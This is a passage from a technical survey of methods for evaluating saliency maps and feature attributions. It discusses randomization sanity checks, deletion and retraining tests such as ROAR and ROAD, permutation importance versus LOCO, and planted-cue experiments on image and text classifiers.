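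Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, thought that guided backpropagation had failed the randomization test partly because of the images used. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network may respond to the digit simply because nothing else is there. A map of the trained network should highlight the digit too, so the two maps can be similar and both correct. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the network learns and which images the researcher tests it on.

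They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map would differ from that of a random network. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, they put two ImageNet pictures side by side, one from each of two groups of objects, and always labeled the pair with the object from the first group. For an espresso next to a baboon, the label was espresso. They fine-tuned a network to about 77% accuracy on these pairs. Its guided backpropagation maps highlighted only the espresso, while those of a random network covered both pictures. By this standard, guided backpropagation passed, as did the gradient.

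Yona and Greenfeld judged only a few example maps by eye, but their result fits the theory of Nie and colleagues fairly well. The second group of objects never determined the label, so the network could learn filters that ignored baboons, and the baboon patches would then drop out of the map. A picture with two objects that are both possible answers would be a harder case, because guided backpropagation would probably produce the same map for each answer.

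### The part of a gradient that no prediction depends on

The gradient passed both tests, but it has a problem that neither test can detect. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then turns the logits f₁, f₂, … into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) considers adding the same function g(x) to every logit. The factor exp(g(x)) then appears in the numerator and every term of the denominator of the softmax, so it cancels and the probabilities stay the same for every input. But the gradient of each logit shifts by the gradient of g, which can be anything. Many saliency methods, including those that Adebayo and colleagues tested, start from the gradient of a logit.

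Suppose a classifier has two input pixels and two classes, with logits f₁ = x₁ and f₂ = 0. The gradient of f₁ is (1, 0), which correctly gives x₂ no importance. Adding g = 5x₂ to both logits changes the gradient of f₁ to (1, 5), so the saliency map shows x₂ as five times more important than x₁, although x₂ still has no effect on any prediction.

The gradient of the log-probability does not have this problem. Since

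log pᵢ = fᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ),

adding g raises both terms on the right by g, and the difference stays the same. In the example, the gradient of log p₁ is (1 − p₁, 0) before and after. A user can therefore avoid the shift by explaining the log-probability instead of the logit. This doesn't make the gradient trustworthy in every respect, because Srinivas and Fleuret also showed that two networks can have nearly equal losses and very different loss gradients.

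If training leaves g free, it is strange that logit gradients look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret offered an explanation that treats exp(fᵢ(x)), up to a constant, as the joint probability of picture x and label i. Bayes' rule then gives exactly the softmax probabilities. On this reading, a classifier contains an implicit model of what pictures of each class look like. If the classes are equally common, the gradient of logit i shows how to change a picture to make it more typical of class i. They suggested that gradient maps look meaningful when this implicit model happens to match the real distribution of pictures.

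To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra term that brings the implicit model closer to the data. The gradient maps became more structured and scored better as explanations, although accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Pushing the implicit model away from the data had the opposite effect on the maps. A logit gradient may therefore show what the network has learned about juncos in general, including things that don't help it tell a junco from a sparrow.

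The weight test cannot show whether a saliency map reflects the implicit model or the decision process, because both are stored in the same weights and randomizing those weights destroys both. To distinguish them, a researcher would need to change the logits without changing the predictions and check whether the map stays the same.

### What survives when only the top layers are random

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a discrepancy between two tests. Guided backpropagation does badly in the weight test, but it beat the plain gradient in a test that blurs the regions each map marks as important and measures how far the network's score falls. The same was true of several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the neurons of the layer below according to their contributions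 and repeats this down to the pixels.

Binder and colleagues found part of the reason in the order of randomization. When only the top layers are random, the lower layers still work as trained. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after randomization. In their LRP maps for VGG-16, lake, grass and skin stayed unimportant, while the outline of a fish and the features of a face stayed visible.

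Strong activations also tend to remain influential under random weights. Suppose one group of channels is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, and a random layer adds them all up. Binder and colleagues proved that when the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group will match or exceed it only about 3% of the time. Some networks, such as ResNet-34, also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized a layer of ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes were still clearly correlated with the original scores. A faithful map should not change much if the output has barely changed.

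The similarity measures also bias the test toward noisy maps. SSIM depends on how two maps vary together, and noise varies independently of everything else, so a map of pure noise does very well on the test. Gradients in deep networks often resemble noise, which may explain part of the plain gradient's success in 2018. Binder and colleagues concluded that the test can show whether randomization affects a map at all, but that nobody should use it to rank the methods that pass.

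Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to repair the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). Their first version averages the maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the picture before comparing them, and randomizes the network from the bottom up. With the noise averaged out, gradient maps stayed much more similar to those from the trained network than they had in the original test, while guided backpropagation scored about the same as before. The gap in SSIM between the best and worst methods on VGG-16 narrowed slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34.

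Their second version does not compare maps with each other. It measures the disorder ξ of a map, as the entropy of a histogram of its scores, and calculates how much this rises when the whole network becomes random:

(ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained).

The idea is that a random network has nothing orderly to explain. Under this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient, the reverse of the 2018 result. Hedström and colleagues checked how consistently each test behaved under small and large disturbances, and found that both new versions were usually somewhat more reliable than the original. On a scale from 0 to 1, the entropy version scored between 0.55 and 0.74, and the original between 0.52 and 0.69.

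The entropy version of the test cannot detect scores that only change position, because a histogram does not record where the scores are. If randomization moved the bright region from the bird to the branch without changing the values in it, the test would show no change.

Hedström and colleagues also noted that every method they tried changed to some degree when they randomized the network, so all of them, including guided backpropagation, passed on a strict yes-or-no reading. To say that a method fails, someone has to decide how much change is enough.

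### How researchers use the tests now

The weight test is now standard in papers that propose or apply saliency methods, and researchers have extended the random-network control to probes and sparse autoencoders. The label test is rarer, perhaps because it requires training another network. *FedXCrop* (2026), a paper on detecting crop diseases in photographs, gives typical figures in its comparison of Grad-CAM with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture. The figures are rank correlations with the original map, averaged over 40 pictures of apple plants.

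| Layers with random weights | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| And the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| And the next four blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| And the next four blocks | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| And the next four blocks | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails because low-level image structure determines much of its map. The last row doesn't support this very well. When the whole network is random, SmoothGrad keeps a correlation of 0.26, not far above Grad-CAM's 0.18, so most of its map came from learned weights. The first two rows are more worrying, because SmoothGrad gives much the same map when the classifier, which turns the learned features into a choice between diseases, is random. A farmer could perhaps use the map to see which spots the network responds to, but not to learn why it diagnosed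 one disease rather than another.

Whether a saliency map passes a randomization test can also depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a map that the network produces as part of its calculation. After full randomization, the map's cosine similarity with the original was still 0.963, which looks like a clear failure, but the overlap between the most important tenth of the patches in the two maps was only 0.109, about what chance would give. Cosine similarity is not very informative here because two smooth maps without negative values have a cosine near 1 wherever their peaks are.

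Some new methods clearly fail the weight-randomization test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three layers of VGG-16, and the maps from its own method, SplitLRP, had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, compared with 0.42 for the plain gradient. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) randomized every weight in a vision transformer, and the maps from a form of LRP still had a correlation of 0.45 with the originals.

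*Playing the Network Backward* also looked at how this happens. Such a method carries the output score back to the pixels along a huge number of paths through the network. The paper found that the distribution over these paths was very different as soon as the first layer was randomized. The method's calculation did depend on the weights, but adding up the paths for each pixel hid much of the difference. This finding is useful for building a better method, but it does not help a user who only gets the map.

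### What a fail and a pass show

If a map stays the same after the network has lost what it learned, it cannot support claims about that network, such as that it relies on the bird and not the branch. Before drawing that conclusion, a researcher should check that randomization changed the network's predictions, and that the similarity does not come from black pixels or from a picture with only one thing in it. A method that fails the test can still have other uses, for instance guided backpropagation, which shows roughly which patches get through the convolutional layers.

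Passing the test supports much less than failing it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that its new network's maps changed a lot under randomization, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". That doesn't follow, because a map can change under randomization without containing any information about the network's decisions. For example, a program could seed a random number generator with the network's weights and paint the resulting noise over the picture. Changing a single weight would completely change the map, so the program would pass with an almost perfect score.

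Researchers can also design a method specifically to pass these tests. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified gradient × input and LRP so that the outlines of birds and digits largely disappeared when the weights were random or the labels were shuffled. This fixed a real fault but didn't show that the remaining scores were correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for reporting saliency results, therefore treats both tests as necessary but not sufficient. To find out whether the network relied on the bird, someone has to change the bird in the image and run the network again.

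## Removing inputs, with and without retraining

The simplest way to change the bird is to erase part of it. If a saliency map is brightest on the junco's bill, painting over the bill should lower the network's score for "junco", and painting over an area where the map is dark should not. Tests based on this idea differ in what replaces the erased pixels and in whether a new network is trained afterwards, which changes what the test measures.

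### The deletion test

In a deletion test, a researcher ranks the pixels of an image by their saliency scores, replaces the top few percent with a fixed colour such as grey or black, and records the network's confidence in its original answer. The researcher repeats this with more pixels each time and plots confidence against the share erased. A small area under the curve counts as good because it means confidence fell early. The insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is good.

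Removing inputs without retraining leaves the network unchanged, which suits an auditor. But a photograph with grey holes in it is unlike anything in the training data. The network's confidence may fall because it relied on the removed pixels, or because it reacts unpredictably to grey holes.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters. They tested ResNet-50, an image network with 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet, on pictures in which a random 90% of the input features had been replaced with the average colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged pictures therefore still contained most of the information needed to name the object, and most of the original drop occurred because they were unlike the pictures the first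 network was trained on.

Strange inputs can also mislead an insertion test. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) searched directly for maps with high insertion scores and found that black images with no content could produce high confidence. The paper also points out that these tests check only the output, and the network may compute the original answer in a different way when the image is damaged.

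Another weakness is that the erasures accumulate. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, give the example of an elephant against the sky. The sky ranks last, so it is erased only after the elephant, and the test never compares their effects on an otherwise intact picture. Wu and colleagues instead erase each group of pixels separately from the intact picture. For every pair of groups, they add the difference in saliency to the total score if erasing the higher-scored group had at least as large an effect, and subtract it if not. They report that the usual deletion scores did not reliably distinguish some advanced methods from random maps. But their own test still replaces the erased pixels with a fixed colour.

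### Erasing and training again

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", to deal with the strange inputs that removing pixels creates. They compute a saliency map for every training and test picture, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each picture's pixels with the average colour, and train five networks from scratch on each damaged dataset. If these networks do badly on damaged test pictures, the saliency method scores well, because it found the pixels with the information. Unlike the label-shuffling test, ROAR keeps the correct labels.

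For comparison, Hooker and colleagues also erased pixels at random and erased the pixels ranked highest by an edge detector. Neither ranking uses the network. The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy with 90% of the pixels erased, on ImageNet and on sets of food and bird photographs.

| Ranking used to erase 90% | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing erased | 76.7% | 84.5% | 66.7% |
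| Random | 63.5% | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% | 69.6% | 44.3% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 78.4% | 56.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 75.7% | 59.8% |
| SmoothGrad-squared | 11.1% | 8.3% | 12.4% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% | 15.7% | 9.2% |

The three basic methods did worse than random erasure, and Hooker and colleagues concluded that the popular methods were no better than guessing at which pixels matter. SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad did far better than anything else. Both compute gradients for 15 noisy copies of the picture; SmoothGrad-squared averages the squared gradients, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients.

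### Two identical features

A small example shows why that conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose again that two features are always equal, with mean 0 and variance 1. The target equals their shared value, and training has produced the model f(x) = x₁, which has zero error.

Shuffling the values of x₁ among the rows of the dataset raises the model's average squared error from 0 to 2, because the model now uses x₁ values from unrelated rows. Shuffling x₂ has no effect. This is the right answer for someone who wants to know which feature the model uses.

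Suppose we instead delete x₁ and retrain. The new model learns to use x₂, and its error is still zero. The error also stays at zero if we delete x₂ and retrain. Retraining measures what the data contain, in this case whether x₁ carries any information that x₂ lacks, while scrambling measures what this model uses. If training had happened to produce f(x) = x₂, the scrambling results would have swapped but the retraining results would have stayed the same, so the retraining results are an explanation of the data.

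ROAR grades saliency maps with retrained networks, so it can give a faithful map a bad grade. A map that correctly highlights x₁ gets no credit, because the new model does just as well without x₁. Hooker and colleagues knew that redundancy could hide a drop in accuracy, and suggested erasing different amounts to look for the point where the last copy of the information disappears. Photographs contain a lot of redundancy, as the 63.5% accuracy shows. The gradient maps' poor grades therefore show that the remaining pixels could replace the erased ones, but not whether the original network used the erased pixels.

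Hooker and colleagues also justified retraining with an artificial dataset that in fact illustrates the problem. It has 16 features, of which only four contain the signal z:

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10.

Hooker and colleagues used a linear model to predict whether a variable z is positive from 16 features. Only four of the features depend on z, and all 16 contain noise and a shared disturbance. They erased the other 12 features first, which they considered the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, and they took this as a false alarm. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until they began erasing the four informative features.

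But the 12 features are suppressor variables, like the patient's sex in the blood-test example. The disturbance is about ten times as large as the signal, and the original model can use those features to cancel it. Erasing them disrupts the cancellation. A retrained model can cancel the disturbance using just the four informative features. The deletion test therefore probably identified the first model's reliance on the other 12 correctly, while ROAR correctly showed that they aren't needed to make predictions from the data.

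### Permutation importance and leave-one-covariate-out

Statisticians had both tests before ROAR. Scrambling gives permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests, models that average many decision trees. Retraining gives leave-one-covariate-out importance, or LOCO. If L is the loss, the two are

permutation: average of L(y, f(x with xⱼ shuffled)) − L(y, f(x))

LOCO: average of L(y, f₋ⱼ(x without xⱼ)) − L(y, f(x)),

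where f₋ⱼ is a new model trained without feature j. *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) objects that LOCO compares the original with "an entirely different model".

Conditional permutation, which *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) defines alongside LOCO, is a compromise that keeps the original model but shuffles xⱼ only in ways that preserve its relation to the other features. The scores for x₁ below are again for f(x) = x₁ with target x₁, as the correlation between the two features varies.

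| Test | Formula | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.8 | Identical features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Conditional permutation | 2(1 − ρ²) | 2 | 0.72 | 0 |
| LOCO | 1 − ρ² | 1 | 0.36 | 0 |

Conditional permutation involves no retraining and still gives identical features zero importance, because permuting x₁ among rows with the same x₂ leaves it unchanged. Like observational Shapley values, it cannot show which of the two features the model uses. Ordinary permutation can, but like interventional Shapley values, it requires running the model on unrealistic inputs.

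*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Giles Hooker and Lucas Mentch, 2019) objects to permuting correlated features without retraining because it tests the model on unrealistic inputs. For example, measuring the importance of pregnancy in a model that also uses gender means testing it on pregnant men as often as pregnant women. In the paper's simulations, random forests and neural networks gave two strongly correlated features higher permutation importance than other features with the same true effect. A linear model ranked all the features correctly.

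They traced the error to inputs far from the training data. When the target was x₁ plus a little noise and x₂ was only correlated with x₁, the forest's predictions did not depend on x₂ where there was training data, but they did where there was none. Permutation importance is therefore misleading about the process that generated the data. It is accurate about the forest, which does respond to x₂ on such inputs, although an auditor may not care how the forest treats impossible cases such as pregnant men.

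LOCO has the opposite problem, in that it assigns zero importance to perfectly correlated features. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, call this technically correct, since one of the features can be dropped without loss, but they expect users to conclude that the model doesn't depend on the feature. They recommend a version of LOCO for questions about the process behind the data, which they distinguish from questions about a particular fitted model. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) derives the same contrast in general form, showing that LOCO shrinks as correlations grow while permutation importance does not.

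When Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features, temperature looked important under permutation but quite unimportant after retraining, presumably because features such as the month contain much of the same information. They recommend removing correlated features in pairs to check for this. *iLOCO* (2025) turns this check into a score by adding the two features' individual LOCO values and subtracting the value for removing both. If two features are identical, removing either one alone leaves the error at 0, while removing both raises it to 1, so the score is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. A strongly negative score indicates that the features are important but can replace each other.

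### When the shape of the hole gives away the label

Retraining has a further problem if the erased region itself contains information. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good saliency map highlights the object, and ROAR erases it. The new network can then get every answer right by looking for the hole, so the good map gets the worst possible grade.

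In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) tested how much real masks reveal about an image's class. They trained a network on only the masks, which are black-and-white patterns showing which pixels ROAR would erase from CIFAR-10 photographs. Its accuracy reached almost 80% with one attribution method's masks, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures.

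They describe the leak with mutual information I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let C be the label, M the mask and x′ the picture after erasing and filling. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side determines how well a retrained network can do. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is what the mask reveals about the label. The last is what the mask would add for someone who already has the filled picture. If the holes are plain grey, anyone can work out the mask from the picture, so the last term is zero and the left side includes everything the mask reveals about the label.

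ROAD, short for "remove and debias", disguises erased pixels by filling each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each have a weight of 1/12. If some neighbours are missing too, the program solves the equations for all missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot recognise filled pixels by their smoothness.

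This made the results much more consistent. With a fixed fill colour, erasing the most important pixels first and erasing the least important first gave unrelated rankings of eight saliency methods, with a rank correlation of −0.01. The new filling raised the correlation to 0.61. It also brought rankings with and without retraining into closer agreement, raising their correlation from 0.15 to 0.84 for the first order and from 0.09 to 0.94 for the second. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining, which cut the time to test one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. Without retraining, ROAD again queries the original network, so its result can be about that network.

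However, the amount of information an erasure removes depends on its shape. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of erasing half of each bird photograph without looking at the network. Networks retrained on photographs missing scattered random pixels reached 71.0% accuracy, while those retrained on photographs missing one random rectangle reached 28.2%. With 90% erased, the figures were 62.0% and 5.3%. A network can guess scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but a rectangle can remove a whole part of the bird, such as its head, which the network can't guess.

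A saliency method can therefore score better just by producing more compact maps. Song and colleagues blurred existing maps without consulting the network, so the blurring could not add information about it. Yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. Before blurring, a measure of how patchy the masks were accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods. SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad probably owe some of their success to the shape of their maps, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods tend to erase whole objects.

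ROAD's filling may add to this bias, because neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so the filling restores a scattered erased pixel almost unchanged. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) also points out that ROAD works only for images. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes a similar unfairness in tests for language models, which remove different amounts of text information for different explanation methods, and it corrects the scores for the expected information loss.

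Researchers still use ROAD to support new methods. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that its method has the best overall ROAD score on three ImageNet networks and that its maps overlap well with object outlines. Both measures would favour compact maps of the object even if the network had relied on the background.

### Explainers that hide the answer in their choice of pixels

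Some explanation methods train a network to choose which pixels to show. One of them, L2X, trains two networks together. A selector takes the whole image as input and picks a few pixels, and a predictor classifies the image from those pixels alone. If the predictor is accurate, the chosen pixels are supposed to be the important ones.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) limited L2X's selector to passing a single pixel of each handwritten digit to the predictor, which still classified 96.0% of the digits correctly. The predictor can identify the digit from the pixel's position, though not from its brightness alone. The selector classifies the digit itself and picks a position to stand for it, such as the top left corner for a 3, and the predictor learns this code. Retraining would not expose this, because a new network would learn the same code.

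Jethani and colleagues' test, EVAL-X, uses a predictor trained without the selector's choices. They train it on pictures in which each pixel has an even chance of being hidden, so the positions of the visible pixels carry no information. With this predictor, accuracy on L2X's single pixels dropped to 11.4%, about chance. They also built an explainer, REAL-X, whose predictor is also trained on random selections. With EVAL-X, its accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%.

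The same thing happened on a yes-or-no task, detecting an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. The pixels chosen by L2X gave 75.0% accuracy with its own predictor but 54.0% under EVAL-X. Two radiologists also ranked four methods' explanations of 50 X-rays, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, and REAL-X came first almost every time.

A selector can also leave out a feature that matters in every case. Suppose a blood test for heart damage determines whether heart imaging or a chest X-ray better predicts a patient's risk. The selector can show only the imaging, and the predictor can infer the blood result from which test it was shown. In three simulations with such a deciding feature, L2X showed the feature in 24% to 62% of cases and REAL-X showed it in all of them.

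EVAL-X detects codes, but it doesn't ensure that an explanation describes the model. When its predictor is trained on the true labels, it estimates how likely each label is given the visible pixels. Jethani and colleagues also allow for training the predictor on a model's outputs, in which case it estimates the model's average output given the visible pixels. Observational Shapley values are computed from this same quantity, and they can give credit to features the model ignores.

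### Do gradients mark the pixels that matter?

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, adapted ROAR to test whether the pixels with the largest gradients are more useful for classification than those with the smallest. Their test, DiffROAR, keeps only the top k percent of pixels in every picture, trains a new network and notes its accuracy, then does the same with the bottom k percent:

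DiffROAR = accuracy with the top k percent − accuracy with the bottom k percent.

A random ranking scores zero on average. Simple fully connected networks had positive scores on photographs of house numbers and scores near zero on pictures of clothes. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the scores were negative whenever k was below 40%, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest. Adversarially trained networks, which learn to resist small malicious changes to a picture, had clearly positive scores.

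DiffROAR retrains, so these scores describe the information in the pixels and only suggest what the original network used. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew where the useful information was. Each picture has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a meaningless square pattern. The digit is on top in half of the pictures.

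Networks trained on BlockMNIST reached 99.99% accuracy, and almost none of their predictions changed when Shah and colleagues blanked out the meaningless block. This deletion test is quite convincing even without retraining, because the strangeness of the altered images could easily explain changed predictions but less easily explain unchanged ones. Yet the gradient maps of standard networks highlighted both blocks.

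Shah and colleagues call this effect, in which the gradient for one picture also marks places where the useful information sits in other pictures, feature leakage. To check, they trained networks on pictures with the digit always on top, and the gradients highlighted only the digit. They also proved a version of the result for a very wide network with one hidden layer. Each input has d blocks, and the signal is in one of the first d/2, chosen at random. For a network of the kind that training tends towards, the gradient has the same size in all of the first d/2 blocks, whichever one holds the signal, and is zero in the rest.

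The gradient is correct as a derivative, since the network would respond to a faint digit stroke in the empty block. It shows which parts of the image the network has learned to respond to across the whole dataset. Someone who reads it as the reason for one decision will mistakenly think that the meaningless pattern affected that decision.

### A breast MRI case

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) examined how much the result of a deletion test depends on how researchers run it. They trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, to classify breast MRI scans as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. The dataset had 1,022 scans, and the network classified 57% of the 116 test scans correctly. They erased patches in the order given by each of several saliency methods and recorded the area under the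 confidence curve, where lower is better.

They removed patches in four ways. Three replaced a patch with a fixed value: black, white, or the darkest value in that scan. The black and white values were far outside the normal range of the scans. The fourth, attention masking, makes the transformer skip the patch, so it needs no replacement value.

| Order of erasing | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
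|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method scored about the same as random erasure, and HiResCAM scored slightly worse. The patches seem to have destroyed the network's confidence wherever they were placed. With attention masking, the same HiResCAM maps did much better than random. A hospital that tested only with black patches would have concluded that none of the maps was worth using.

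Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking for this reason. It is probably the best of the four, but a network trained only on complete scans may still react oddly to missing patches. Which method ranks first also depends on where the test stops. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout tied over the whole curve, but rollout was slightly ahead over the first 30% of erasures (0.110 against 0.117).

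A deletion test can also be unfair when only some of the maps are specific to a class. Grad-CAM explains the score for one class, such as "malignant", whereas a plain attention map is the same for every class. The test measures confidence in one class, so it favours methods that are given that class. Poolpol and colleagues made Grad-CAM comparable by averaging its maps over the three classes, and its score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for random erasure. Plain attention from the last layer scored 0.407. The averaged version also used the absolute size of the gradients, so the loss of class information may not explain the whole change. Without the averaged version, though, Grad-CAM would have looked much more faithful than plain attention.

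## Retraining on altered data to check what an explanation tracks

Nobody knows which parts of a breast scan a network relies on, so a deletion test on scans can't be checked against a known answer. Researchers can create a known answer by building the training data themselves. They plant a cue, such as a watermark that appears mostly on one class of pictures, train a network that should learn to use it, and check whether the explanation shows the cue. They then train another network on data where the cue is useless and compare the two networks' explanations of the same test pictures. ROAR also involves retraining, but it uses the new networks to grade an explanation of the old one, whereas this method explains the new networks themselves.

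### One watermark and three training sets

Clark and colleagues did this with photographs of 4,800 cats and 4,800 dogs. In their confounded training set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the same translucent watermark in the same place. In the balanced set, half of each had it, and in a third set none did. They trained 25 networks on each set, using five random starts and five ways of splitting the data.

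Before looking at any saliency maps, they tested the networks on all three kinds of pictures. The table gives the percent chance that a network ranks a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat, where guessing would give 50.

| Training set | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark on half of each | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
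| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermark | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The confounded networks did much worse once the watermark was no longer correlated with dogs, so they had relied on it. The balanced networks' performance hardly changed. A faithful map should therefore give the watermark clearly more weight for the confounded networks than for the balanced ones.

Clark and colleagues made two copies of each test picture, one with the watermark and one without, and computed importance maps with five methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP. They divided the average importance inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. This ratio was around 2 for pictures with a watermark and around 1 for pictures without, regardless of the training set. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method.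 Whether the training set was confounded or balanced explained only 2% to 3%. An edge filter gave much the same results. The maps depended far more on the picture than on the network, so they were mostly explanations of the data.

Some of the maps seem to have followed brightness. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the colour code reversed, so that high numbers meant dark pixels, the networks did just as well. But for Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, adding the watermark now lowered the importance they assigned to its area instead of raising it.

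The comparison has some weaknesses. A balanced network may use the watermark as a suppressor, so the correct weight for it may not be zero. The researchers also took the absolute value of every pixel's score, which would hide the difference between a watermark whose pixels all push towards "dog" and one whose pixels cancel out. Finally, the watermark got the most importance in the networks trained without it. This surprising result is partly right, because those networks' score fell from 89.8 to 84.7 when the watermark appeared mostly on dogs.

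Even so, the result weakens a well-known example of LRP's success. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that an LRP map highlighted a photographer's watermark for a network that distinguished horses from cars, and the network turned out to be using the watermark as a shortcut. Clark and colleagues used the same LRP settings, and their maps highlighted the watermark even when relying on it would not have helped the network tell the classes apart.

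### Forcing the network to use the cue

A network may ignore a planted cue if it can get the answer another way. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, checked an earlier dataset of dogs and birds in which the background perfectly predicted the animal. A network trained on these pictures did well with the background alone and also with the animal alone, so an attribution map that highlighted the animal could have been correct. The dataset's makers had assumed that a correct map would highlight only the background.

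Zhou and colleagues solve this by randomly changing some of the labels. In a task with two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then add the cue according to the new label. A network that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. With r = ½, the original picture contains no information about the label. If a network reaches 95% accuracy, it must be using the cue, and nearly all of the attribution should fall on the area the cue can occupy. This also applies to pictures without the cue, because its absence is evidence for the other class. For larger r, a perfect classifier can use both the cue and the original picture, but the cue's Shapley value should still be at least 1.5 − r of the total, or 70% when r = 0.8.

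They trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species with r = ½. The cue was a watermark, blur, pixel noise, or a change in brightness or hue. Among the 70% of networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution in the altered area. That area covered 40% of the picture, so a random map would have scored 40%. The maps tended to show the presence of a watermark better than its absence, which could mislead someone who asks why a network gave a negative answer.

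The same test works on text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Because the labels were random, the network must have used the articles to reach its accuracy of over 97%. Such networks are often explained by their attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to the network's summary of the review. Articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the total attention weight. Models that first select a few words and then classify the review from those alone selected almost exclusively articles. But when only half of each review had articles that matched the label, some of these models also picked articles from the other half.

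Yang and Kim varied the strength of the cue. They trained ten networks to recognise scenes, pasting dogs into the pictures of one scene type for the first network, two for the second, and so on up to all ten. The dog identifies the scene if it appears only in bamboo forests and is useless if it appears in every scene type. Removing the dogs from the bamboo forest pictures lowered the first network's accuracy on those pictures from 97% to 78%, and the last network's from 95% to 93%. The drop stayed between 14 and 21 points for networks trained with dogs in up to six scene types and then almost vanished, rather than shrinking gradually.

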